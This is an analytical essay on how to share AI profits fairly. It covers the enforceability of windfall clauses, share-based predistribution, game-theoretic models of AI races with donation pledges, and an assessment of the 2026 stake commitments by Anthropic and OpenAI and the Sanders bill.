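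The $10 trillion figure applies to Bostrom's version, where the firm gives away everything above a trillion dollars. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm that earned $11 trillion in 2060 would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that fighting the clause in court. Legal spending also has diminishing returns, because another billion dollars may not change the verdict once the best lawyers have studied all the evidence. But a firm that owed $1.7 trillion would still have good reason to look for a loophole.

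A firm might also break the contract openly. *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law, explains why this could be the cheaper choice. Suppose a firm owes $488 billion, fighting the case would cost $50 billion, and there is a 60% chance that a court would make it pay in full. Refusing to pay would then cost the firm $343 billion on average. Paying voluntarily would be cheaper only if its chance of losing were above 90%.

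The firm might even get away with paying much less than it owed. English judges disregard losses they consider too speculative, and a judge might not believe that an unfinished AI system was about to earn trillions. Judges also won't order a firm to keep its promise if that would force it to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that selling the technology wouldn't let a firm escape the clause, because the firm would demand a price that reflected the future profits, and the clause would apply to that price. This argument holds only if the firm knows what the technology is worth. If the firm and the buyer both valued it at $200 billion in 2060, the sale alone would be too small to trigger a payment, and the buyer could keep whatever it earned later.

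American law may offer more protection in one respect. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware would probably have only three years after the company signed the clause to challenge it. A judge would also hesitate to block payments to beneficiaries who had done nothing wrong.

English competition law could cause a different problem. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers it unlikely, but possible, that regulators would treat widespread adoption of the clause as a way for rivals to limit competition, which would make the agreements void. It therefore advises firms not to publicise their promises loudly. Firms that followed this advice would lose some of the public goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

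No contract can guarantee that courts will stay honest. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributors a stake in the firm, making the firm pay the distributors' legal costs, and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in court. A government has police and tax inspectors, so it may be better than the distributors at collecting the money. But a firm that could corrupt the courts might also persuade the government not to tax it.

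### Spreading ownership beforehand

If it is hard to hold a very rich firm to its promises, it might be better to prevent wealth from becoming so concentrated. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who wrote the Collective Intelligence Project's criticism of the clause, call this alternative predistribution. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they contrast living on payments, and hoping nobody will cut them, with owning productive assets and being able to use AI for one's own purposes. They base their case on Rawls, who preferred a "property-owning democracy", where many people have capital and skills, to a welfare state that leaves most capital with a few.

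Their proposals include training, cheaper access to AI in poor countries, a public allowance of computing power, and funds that give citizens shares in AI companies. A lorry driver, for instance, might receive shares in the company whose self-driving lorries replaced them. They cite as a precedent the GI Bill, which gave American veterans education, mortgages and business loans after the Second World War.

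Shares would cost the workers far less if they bought early. Suppose that in the hundred-person example, the AI industry earns $1 million a year before the technology succeeds, and its shares cost twenty times its yearly earnings. The workers would need 46% of the shares to receive as much in dividends as the windfall clause would pay them. That stake would cost each worker $115,000, almost three years' pay. Once the industry earned $67 million a year, it would cost each worker $7.7 million.

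The workers couldn't easily afford even the lower price, and they would lose money if AI failed. The price would also rise as soon as investors expected AI to succeed. A government could buy the shares for them, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that corporate boards often have defences against anyone who acquires more than 10 to 15% of a company. A windfall clause requires much less at the start.

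It is also unclear how much training would help if machines could do every job better than people. Huang and Manning answer that people could still own AI systems and delegate work to them. This is a good reason to spread ownership, but not to spend heavily on job skills that may soon lose their value. The Collective Intelligence Project also concedes that some of its proposals, such as tax incentives that favour personal AI assistants over services for large companies, could slow growth for a while.

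Widespread ownership would protect workers in many cases where the clause pays nothing. A worker with shares in a thousand AI companies would receive dividends however the profits were divided among those companies. The alternatives would do less for a poor person abroad. The GI Bill helped American veterans, and a national fund would pay its own country's citizens. Cheaper AI and better internet access would help people in poor countries but give them no share of the profits, so they would still have reason to want a global windfall clause.

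A clause that paid in shares could combine the two approaches. When the firm signed, it would issue special shares to a trust that benefits everyone, and these would pay almost nothing unless profits became extremely large. The trust would already own the shares, so it wouldn't have to win them in court. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* suggests that if the firm refused to issue them, English courts would be more willing to order it to hand over unique shares than to order it to keep a promise to pay money. The contract would have to stop the firm from issuing so many new shares that the trust's stake became worthless.

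O'Keefe and colleagues would give such shares no votes, to avoid the legal problems that come with large stakes in companies. People who wanted a say could elect the trustees but still couldn't tell the firm what to build. The trust would also own nothing in companies that hadn't signed, so workers would need some other claim on the profits of chip makers and landowners.

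## Checking whether developers would accept a design

A voluntary plan depends on developers agreeing to it, but a developer might refuse a plan that is fair to everyone. To a contractualist, that refusal counts as an objection only if the plan would seriously burden someone.

### When a refusal counts as an objection

In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. G. A. Cohen used the cut to criticise people who demand incentives they could do without. According to *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), defenders of the cut argue that public policy should make the worst off better off. They say that if the rate goes back to 60%, highly paid people will work less hard, which will make the worst off poorer, so the rate should stay at 40%.

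An economist can make this argument without embarrassment. Cohen objected to highly paid managers making it to poor people, because the managers themselves decide whether the second premise is true. A kidnapper could similarly argue that children should be with their parents, that this child will come home only if the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may be wise to pay, but the kidnapper's argument doesn't justify the demand to them.

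Cohen distinguished two readings of the difference principle. The lax reading allows any inequality that benefits the worst off, given what talented people choose to demand. The strict reading allows only inequality that would be necessary whatever those people chose. In the hundred-person example, if the owner and the affluent could work and invest just as much for an equal share, each worker could have $800,000 instead of $550,000. On the strict reading, the workers go without that extra $250,000 only because richer people are unwilling to work and invest as much for an equal share.

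Rawlsians reply that the difference principle applies to institutions, and that people may choose their jobs and bargain over pay within fair rules. They add that people must be able to check whether others follow a public rule, and it is hard to tell whether a surgeon who wants more money is greedy or exhausted. Cohen's standard also seems to have no natural limit, since almost everyone has a little more than somebody else. Cohen answered that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, but that their everyday choices can harm the worst off as much as any law.

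These replies defend a surgeon better than they do an AI company. A company that negotiates with a government over how to share AI profits is helping to design institutions, and even a strict Rawlsian wants the difference principle to govern those. Auditors can also inspect the company's accounts. If the accounts show that lenders would stop paying for data centres under the plan, workers have a reason to object to it too. If the company could carry on and simply wants more, its refusal is a threat, and the terms it wins aren't fair even if the government has to accept them.

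A developer might also say that a rival who hadn't signed would overtake it. The firms could prevent that only by acting together.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues give an example of how little a windfall clause might cost a firm in expectation. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, and otherwise owed nothing. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the present cost at $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply a payment by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method is to divide it by 1.1, which gives a present cost of $1.08 billion.

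The firm's prospects matter far more than the formula. If a firm saw a 10% chance of owing the same sum in ten years, its expected cost would be about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn that "the clock is ticking", because a firm that expects a windfall has much less reason to sign.

It might also have less legal freedom to do so. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware must act in its interests, and courts there use the limit on tax deductions for charity, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to reasonable giving. O'Keefe and colleagues think a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that doesn't mean the grant was excessive when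 Facebook made it. By the same reasoning, directors who could already see a windfall coming would find the promise harder to defend.

In return, the firm might gain goodwill among customers, better recruits and protection from hostile governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI researchers may react differently, since many are paid partly in shares, which the clause would make less valuable. The political benefit could be larger. A government might hesitate to seize a company that had promised money to its citizens, and other countries would have a reason to protest if it did. All these benefits would begin when the firm signed, decades before it might have to pay.

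Workers have reason to be wary of the political motive for signing a windfall clause. If signing prevented the difference principle from being adopted in the hundred-person example, it would cost each worker $143,000 a year. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that directors owe their loyalty to shareholders, so a signature is evidence that the firm does not expect a windfall soon, and the firms most willing to sign may be the least likely to pay.

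### What investors could lose

Investors value a share by the money they expect it to bring them, so any expected payment under the clause makes the firm worth less. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfalls are too unlikely to make up much of a firm's value, but an unlikely outcome can account for most of it. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 99% chance of being worth $50 billion. Its expected value is $149.5 billion, and two thirds of that comes from the 1% chance. A clause that gave away a tenth of the company's value in the $10 trillion case would make the company worth 7% less today, and one that gave away 59% would make it worth 39% less.

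An investor choosing between two otherwise identical companies would buy the one that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this concern is valid, and suggest paying recipients in shares and giving new investors a superior claim to the profits. Paying in shares makes little difference, because a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Giving investors priority if the company goes bankrupt doesn't help either, because a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the clause.

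Exempting new shares altogether would attract investors, but it would let a company escape most of its promise. A start-up with 100 shares could promise half its windfall and then sell 900 exempt shares, which would reduce the promise to 5% of the windfall.

Investors would lose from the promise, but much of their objection is that they would be at a disadvantage to investors in other firms. That disadvantage disappears if every competing firm makes the same promise.

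### How a shared pledge changes the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model what happens when all the rivals sign. They start from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms race for a single prize:

1. Each of $n$ firms has a capability somewhere between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely.
2. Each firm chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
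3. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every firm.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1-e$. The number $e$ is the enmity between firms, which measures how bad a rival's victory is, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

Suppose the firms can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next firm by $\Delta$. The rival could win by being slightly more than $\Delta$ less safe than the leader, which would be worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Losing would be worth $(1-e)s$. The rival therefore holds back as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

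$$s_{top} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1, if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. If the enmity were only 0.25, it could be completely safe and still win.

Bova and colleagues then add a pledge. The pledged share $\tau$ is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, $e_{wc}$, measures how bad a firm finds giving the prize away, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The whole prize is now worth

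$$(1-\tau) + \tau(1-e_{wc}) = 1-\tau e_{wc}$$

to the winner. The donated part is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so the firms are competing only for the part that the winner keeps. This multiplies the enmity between them by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

With lower enmity, a rival has less reason to overtake by cutting safety, and the leader can afford to be more careful.

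### Signing before anyone leads

In the main example, two firms have $\mu=2$ and $e=0.5$ and don't yet know their capabilities. Averaged over all the possible leads, expected safety without a pledge is 0.77. A firm has an equal chance of winning and losing, so its expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.77) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)(0.77) \approx 0.58$$

With a full pledge, neither firm cares who wins, so both choose full safety and each gets $1-e_{wc}$. They are better off signing if $e_{wc}$ is below about 0.42. The table shows what happens if the firms quite like the causes they would pay for ($e_{wc}=0.3$) and if they like them less ($e_{wc}=0.5$).

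| Pledged share | Safety, $e_{wc}=0.3$ | Payoff, $e_{wc}=0.3$ | Safety, $e_{wc}=0.5$ | Payoff, $e_{wc}=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, expected safety falls to 0.55 and each firm's payoff to 0.33, so they would accept a full pledge with a donation enmity of up to 0.67. They would rather give the prize to causes they dislike than keep racing, even if they disliked those causes more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues advise policymakers not to make the race more dangerous to get firms to sign, since the negotiations could still fail.

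An early pledge is closer to a bargain among owners of AI companies than to a choice behind a veil of ignorance. Firms that pledge early don't know whether they will win, so they average a winner's payoff and a loser's, as Harsanyi's chooser does behind the veil. But they do know that they are developers and not translators, and they go back to racing if they can't agree.

The right-hand columns of the table show why that matters. Suppose a full pledge would go to the world's poorest people, and the firms' donation enmity is 0.5. Both firms would refuse, because each would expect 0.50 instead of 0.58. Everyone else would then face a 23% chance of disaster and receive nothing if things went well. Their complaint about the refusal is much stronger than either firm's complaint about the pledge, so neither firm could reasonably reject the pledge.

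### Signing once a leader has emerged

Suppose instead that the firms wait until they know who is ahead, and the leader's safety is 0.5. The smallest pledge that makes the leader completely safe is

$$\tau = \frac{1-s_{top}}{1-e_{wc}\,s_{top}}$$

With a donation enmity of 0.3, this is 0.5/0.85, or about 59%. The leader is then certain to receive a prize it values at $1-0.59\times0.3$, or about 0.82. Without the pledge, it had an even chance of a prize worth 1, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.82 even though it gives away more than half the money.

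The result depends on how the firm feels about the causes and on how safe it would have been anyway.

| Leader's safety without a pledge | Donation enmity | Smallest pledge for full safety | Leader's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 59% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 71% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 77% | 0.46 (refuses) |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 85% | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.92 |

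A developer with a comfortable lead would therefore offer 26%, and one in a desperate race would offer 85%. A displaced worker needs the money equally in both cases, yet the public receives more when the firms are more dangerous. Rawls's objection to bargains that depend on threats applies here too.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw from an early pledge after learning who was ahead, but their formulas imply that the leader often would. A leader that has promised everything gets $1-e_{wc}$ if it keeps the promise and $\Delta/e$ (up to 1) if the agreement collapses. With a donation enmity $e_{wc}$ of 0.3, it would prefer to withdraw whenever its lead $\Delta$ is more than 0.35, which happens in 68% of races in the two-firm example. In 56% of races, the leader is so far ahead that it would be completely safe without a pledge, so the promise only lowers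 its payoff.

Bova and colleagues based their conclusion on how much a leader could dislike the causes and still find at least one late pledge worth signing. This result doesn't show that the leader would keep the full pledge it had already made. Early pledges need strong enforcement because they can pay the public more.

### Promises, rivals and the missing public

Bova and colleagues suggest using an assurance contract to get everyone to sign. Each firm's promise takes effect only if all its rivals promise too, so a firm can sign without fear of being the only one to give up its profits. But this gives every firm a veto, and the firm that cares least about disaster could use its veto to demand special terms. The contract might also need the signatures of state-backed developers abroad and of companies that don't exist yet.

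The model assumes that the winner pays and that safety responds very strongly to the size of the prize. In the model, a full pledge always produces perfect safety, as though researchers already knew how to build safe AI and only needed time. Bova and colleagues don't estimate real firms' enmity, so the 0.42 limit illustrates the mechanism but can't predict who would sign.

The model accounts for the public only through how firms feel about donations. A firm with a donation enmity of 0.1 might care deeply about malaria, or it might want a museum named after it. Suppose the prize is the $67 million that the owner earns from unshared AI in the hundred-person example. A 59% pledge, divided among the workers, would raise each worker's income to about $513,000. If the owner spent the same amount on favourite projects instead, the workers' incomes could stay at $20,000. The model would still rate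 the two pledges as equally good, so long as the owner liked them equally.

### Newer models of the race

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that a smaller prize reduces racing, but suggests that a pledge alone would leave some danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on more capable AI. In the main illustrative scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists, with a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. A common rule that set the best pace for the labs as a group would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

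In the main scenario, half of the value at stake is a prize for the leading lab. If the prize were only a quarter of the value, the risk would fall to 49%. Gan doesn't model donations, but the payoff formula implies that the labs would have to pledge to donate two thirds of the prize to lower the risk that far, if they placed no value on the donated money. If each lab valued a donated dollar at 70 cents, a pledge of about 39% would be enough. Even a full pledge would leave a 12% risk, because each lab would still bear only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

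The labs might still want such an agreement. On Gan's figures, each lab's expected payoff would be about 60% higher if all three gave up the whole prize, even if they saw no value in the donations, because they would be much more likely to survive. If the race carried only a 25% risk, the same agreement would lower each lab's expected payoff by more than 40%. Whether a developer would sign could therefore depend on how dangerous it thinks its own product is.

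One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If it slowed to the rule's pace, its rivals would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall 27% as much as under the rule. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the labs would also put more computing power into capability research. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another recent model, in which a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly promising to go more slowly.

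*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies two developers deciding when to deploy. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with deploying second. This assumes that the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If waiting makes AI safer, the harm no longer cancels out.

Tan proposes that the winner share the prize with the loser. Let $q$ be the chance that AI is safe, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ the cost of catastrophe to each developer. The loser's share has to be at least

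$$S^{*} = \frac{(1-q)D}{I+2(1-q)D}$$

to stop the developers from deploying before it is worthwhile for the two of them together. If $q$ is 80%, $I$ is $1 trillion and $D$ is $10 trillion, the loser must get 40%.

Tan calls this a windfall clause, but the money goes to a competitor. In the same model, the winner would have to give away 80% if the money went to the public instead, because a dollar given to the public narrows the gap between winner and loser by one dollar, while a dollar paid to the loser narrows it by two. Paying rivals is therefore the cheaper way to slow the race, but its only benefit to displaced workers is safety.

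*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries and suggests that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions the further possibility of offering countries a share of the benefits only if they adopt common safety standards.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that may slow down without sharing any money. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. According to Gan, such pacing is harder to sustain in the model when firms can hide their capabilities. People in the laboratory behaved somewhat like the firm behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants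 who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A pledge that makes losing less painful could therefore help most with the firms most tempted to cut corners.

### Which concessions cost fairness

Several changes would make a plan easier for developers to accept, but some would leave the people the plan is meant to help worse off.

| Feature | Why developers would like it | Cost to fairness |
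|---|---|---|
| Signing early | Nobody knows who will have to pay | Small, if people can revise the terms later |
| Requiring all major rivals to sign | No signer falls behind | Small, but one refusal stops every payment |
| Paying investors a limited return first | They can still raise money | Small, while workers also need the investment |
| Reducing the pledge when taxes rise | The total burden stays below 100% | Moderate, because people abroad may lose their share |
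| Letting firms choose the causes | Donation enmity falls | Large |
| Paying the losing firms | A smaller pledge slows the race | Large |
| Waiting until there is a leader | It pays only what safety requires | Large |

The first three features are compatible with a fair plan, but whether the fourth is depends on the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting an independent global body decide when a tax should replace the clause, so that a badly designed national tax couldn't cancel payments to the rest of the world.

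Letting firms choose the causes is the hardest concession to avoid, because a firm may refuse to sign if it dislikes the recipients. Firms could have the right to block a few specific uses of the money, such as funding a competitor or a political party, without choosing who receives the rest. Letting firms take credit for their payments is another small concession, as long as poor people don't have to praise a firm to be paid.

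These concessions may not be enough. In the two-firm example, the firms will still turn down a full pledge if donation enmity stays at 0.5. A government could then impose a tax. It should listen to the firms' objections about investment, which it can check against their accounts, but it has no duty to compensate them for losing the chance to win everything.

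## Judging the commitments and bills of 2026

In 2026, the heads of three AI companies offered to give away shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of the largest companies' shares. These plans share ownership early instead of profits later, so they can be worth a lot before a company has earned anything.

### The offers and the bill

In October, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the company had moved the shares by 26 October, when it filed for a stock-market listing. It first sold shares to the public in November, at $83 each. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic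 reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*.

Anthropic says the fund lets it pursue its mission in new ways, more flexibly and on a larger scale. One example it gives is the labour market, since AI may create enormous wealth and still make life unstable for many workers. The company had already promised $200 million to study and address that problem, and thinks "bolder approaches may be needed". The fund is a limited liability company instead of a charity so that it can pay people directly as well as give to non-profit organisations.

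OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, the fund would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they had ever bought shares. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that by July, as political pressure rose, OpenAI was in early talks about a public ownership deal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5%, which OpenAI would donate so that the fund cost taxpayers nothing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share what AI earns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns a large part of it, about 26% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

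Sanders wants much more. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes his bill as a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs. Hale's *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (2026) reports Sanders's view that the public would only be taking back its own property.

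Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX also develops AI, promised one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Size | Trigger | Recipients | Who controls the money | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | 5% at first | None for the 5%, then up to 2% more whenever the share price rises by half | Undecided | Anthropic's board, later four managers | The shares have moved, but further additions are optional |
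| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% in 2025 | None | Causes the foundation chooses | The foundation's board | The foundation owns the shares |
| OpenAI's offer to the government | 1 to 5% | A deal with the government | US citizens | The government | No |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest companies | Congress passing the bill | The US public | A seven-member commission | Yes, if it becomes law |
| Musk's promise | One SpaceX share per child | None | American children | Presumably their families | No |

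### What 5% would buy

Five per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion. Divided equally, that is about $6 for each person in the world or $150 for each US resident, and they would receive it only once. At the November share price, Anthropic's fund holds about $70.3 billion, which comes to $8.50 per person worldwide or $205 per US resident. (The stake is now nearer 4.7% of the company, because Anthropic has issued new shares since June.)

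The money would do more if it went to fewer people. It could replace $20,000 of lost pay for each of 3.5 million workers for one year. If the fund spent only 4% of its value each year so that the money lasted, it could do the same for about 140,000 workers a year.

At today's values, even half of the AI industry wouldn't pay for a basic income. At the same 4%, a fund would need about $103 trillion to give every US resident $12,000 a year. If the fund owned half of the industry, the whole industry would have to be worth $206 trillion, 137 times what Anthropic was worth in November.

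A stake could become that valuable if AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income, as they do in the hundred-person example. Suppose a fund in that example owns a share of the whole AI industry and pays out its share of the $67 million in profits. The table shows each worker's yearly income, including the $20,000 they still earn.

| Fund's stake | Only the 80 workers share it | All 100 people share it | All 2,500 people share it |
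|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $61,900 | $53,500 | $21,300 |
| 14% | $137,000 | $114,000 | $23,800 |
| 50% | $439,000 | $355,000 | $33,400 |

A 5% stake that pays only the workers is almost the same as the $60,000 minimum income and fails for the same reason. On the logarithmic measure, a worker who could have benefited from a 50% stake has a complaint of 1.96 against the 5% stake, while the owner's complaint against the 50% stake is 0.64. Workers would prefer the smaller stake only if output fell so far under the larger one that profits dropped by more than 90%, because half of the profits would then be less than 5% of today's. But even a 50% stake would not restore the workers' old pay if everyone in the wider world had an equal claim to it.

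Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if AI disrupts work on a large scale, he expects the main challenge to be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" rather than encouraging growth (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the smaller stake will be harder to defend, because investors' best argument for keeping the other 95% is that growth needs encouragement. They can still make that argument today, while companies are raising money for data centres.

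### Anthropic's fund and the worker without a claim

A call-centre worker who loses her job to a system built on Claude might get help from Anthropic's fund, but the fund doesn't owe her anything. According to *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), an account of the final prospectus by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, Anthropic's board will decide on payments until it approves rules for the fund. Four managers will then take over. They are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a charity that widens access to health care in poorer countries.

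Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's trustees as financially disinterested, so he should have less reason than the other three to protect the company's profits. But all four help to run or oversee Anthropic, and none of them is accountable to the worker. The company also owns the fund outright, so moving the shares into it didn't by itself give anyone else a right to them.

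Critics raised this point early. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, who said in October that the announcement was "more of an intention" than an act. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see evidence. He also warned against the arrogance of earlier technology billionaires who assumed they would be good at philanthropy.

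Anthropic has since moved the shares, which partly answers Mittendorf. It also gets no tax deduction until it passes shares on to a public charity, so it can't claim a tax benefit while keeping the money. Anthropic says that in the coming months it will explain how the fund will be governed. One drawback of a limited liability company's flexibility is that it doesn't have to pay out anything. American law requires a private foundation to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be about $3.5 billion here.

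The larger uncertainty is how the stake grows. The first milestone is a share price of $124.50, 50% above the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares, and each later milestone is 50% above the last. The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the stake once the price has closed above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days and has averaged above it over the last ten days before the addition. Anthropic compares this with the common practice of giving executives more shares as their company becomes more valuable.

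Suppose the share price rises tenfold, which takes it past five milestones. If the board adds the full 2% each time, the fund owns almost 14% of the company and has about $2.3 trillion, or $270 for each person in the world. If the board never adds anything, the fund has $703 billion, or $85 each. More than two thirds of the $2.3 trillion depends on additions that the board is free not to make.

Making the additions automatic would be easy to justify. Investors could read about them before buying, and someone whose $100 of shares had grown to $150 would lose only about $3 when the company issued another 2%, a trivial loss compared with what the worker would lose if the board kept the shares. A fall in the share price would hurt investors far more, but the company would make no addition then.

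Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good, but apart from the fund, most of that depends on individuals. The seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth some $140 billion in November, and have each promised to give away 80% of their holdings. That would be $112 billion, considerably more than the fund has, but the prospectus describes these promises as voluntary and revocable. Employees have also made pledges, which Anthropic matches with new shares, at a cost of $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

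Anthropic could answer the call-centre worker by moving the shares to an independent trust. The trust's rules would name the people it had to help, such as workers who lose their livelihood to AI and people in extreme poverty, and would let them go to court if it ignored them. Anthropic could still leave part of the money free for unforeseen problems. Until it does something like this, she has no reason to accept the fund as a plan for giving her a share, though it is a large and welcome gift.

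### OpenAI's foundation and its offer to the government

The OpenAI Foundation is a separate non-profit, so its shares are already outside the company. They were worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured. The foundation committed $1 billion this year while it built up its ability to make grants. A 5% annual payout would have been $6.5 billion. A person with a curable disease can ask why the foundation doesn't sell more of its shares now.

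The foundation could answer that the shares may soon be worth ten times as much, and that selling them too fast would weaken its control of a company it is supposed to keep to its mission. That is a good answer for many causes, since a school built in five years is still useful, but a bad one for someone who will be dead by then. A required minimum payment each year, spent first on deadly but treatable conditions, would address this problem and leave the foundation most of its shares.

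OpenAI's offer to the government is much smaller. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, 1 to 5% of it would bring each US resident a one-time sum of $30 to $150. A worker who loses $20,000 a year still has good reason to object. The April proposal is better designed because it covers the whole industry, so it would pay a worker whose employer replaced her with a rival's product. However, it would need companies other than OpenAI to contribute.

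OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public next year, so now is a good time to set the size of the stake. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies such offerings, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's early announcement let investors "know what they're buying". If OpenAI commits before it lists to a stake that grows with the company, later investors can't object that the terms changed.

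Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem that the government would both regulate OpenAI and own part of it. Suppose a safety rule would lower the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 10%. The rule would cost the public fund $7.5 billion if it held a 5% stake and $75 billion if it held 50%. Someone later harmed by an unsafe system could object that officials had a financial reason to allow it.

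The government already has some of this conflict, because it taxes corporate profits at 21% and so collects more when AI companies earn more. But a share price moves on the day officials announce a new rule, and voters might blame those officials for shrinking their dividend. Keeping the fund's managers separate from the regulators would help, and so would spreading the fund's money over many industries.

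### Taking half of the largest companies

The Sanders bill is the only proposal of 2026 that comes close to transferring as much as a contractualist would want. If the whole AI industry in the hundred-person example gave up half of its shares and everyone received an equal part of the profits from those shares, each worker would have $355,000 and the owner about $33.8 million. In the earlier deadlock example, half is also the most the owner could be made to give up, although the workers there could insist on $500,000.

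At today's prices, half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, or about $2,190 per US resident. If everyone had an equal claim on the fund and the share price held, anyone with less than about $4,400 in Anthropic stock would gain more than they lost, including the many Americans who own none. Someone with $10,000 of the stock in a pension would be about $2,800 poorer, and could fairly ask why the bill treats them the same as a founder with $20 billion.

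Investors can also object that the tax comes all at once. It is hard to believe that such a tax will be "one-time", because a government that has taken half of an industry can do so again. If investors see a 20% chance of losing half again, they will pay 10% less for a new share, and companies will find it harder to raise money. The bill could meet both objections by exempting small holdings and collecting the shares over ten years at a rate known in advance.

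The bill's legality is also uncertain. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a Congressional Research Service report warning that companies and shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. A court's ruling wouldn't settle whether the transfer is fair. But if workers have to wait years for that ruling, a smaller tax that no court can overturn may serve them better.

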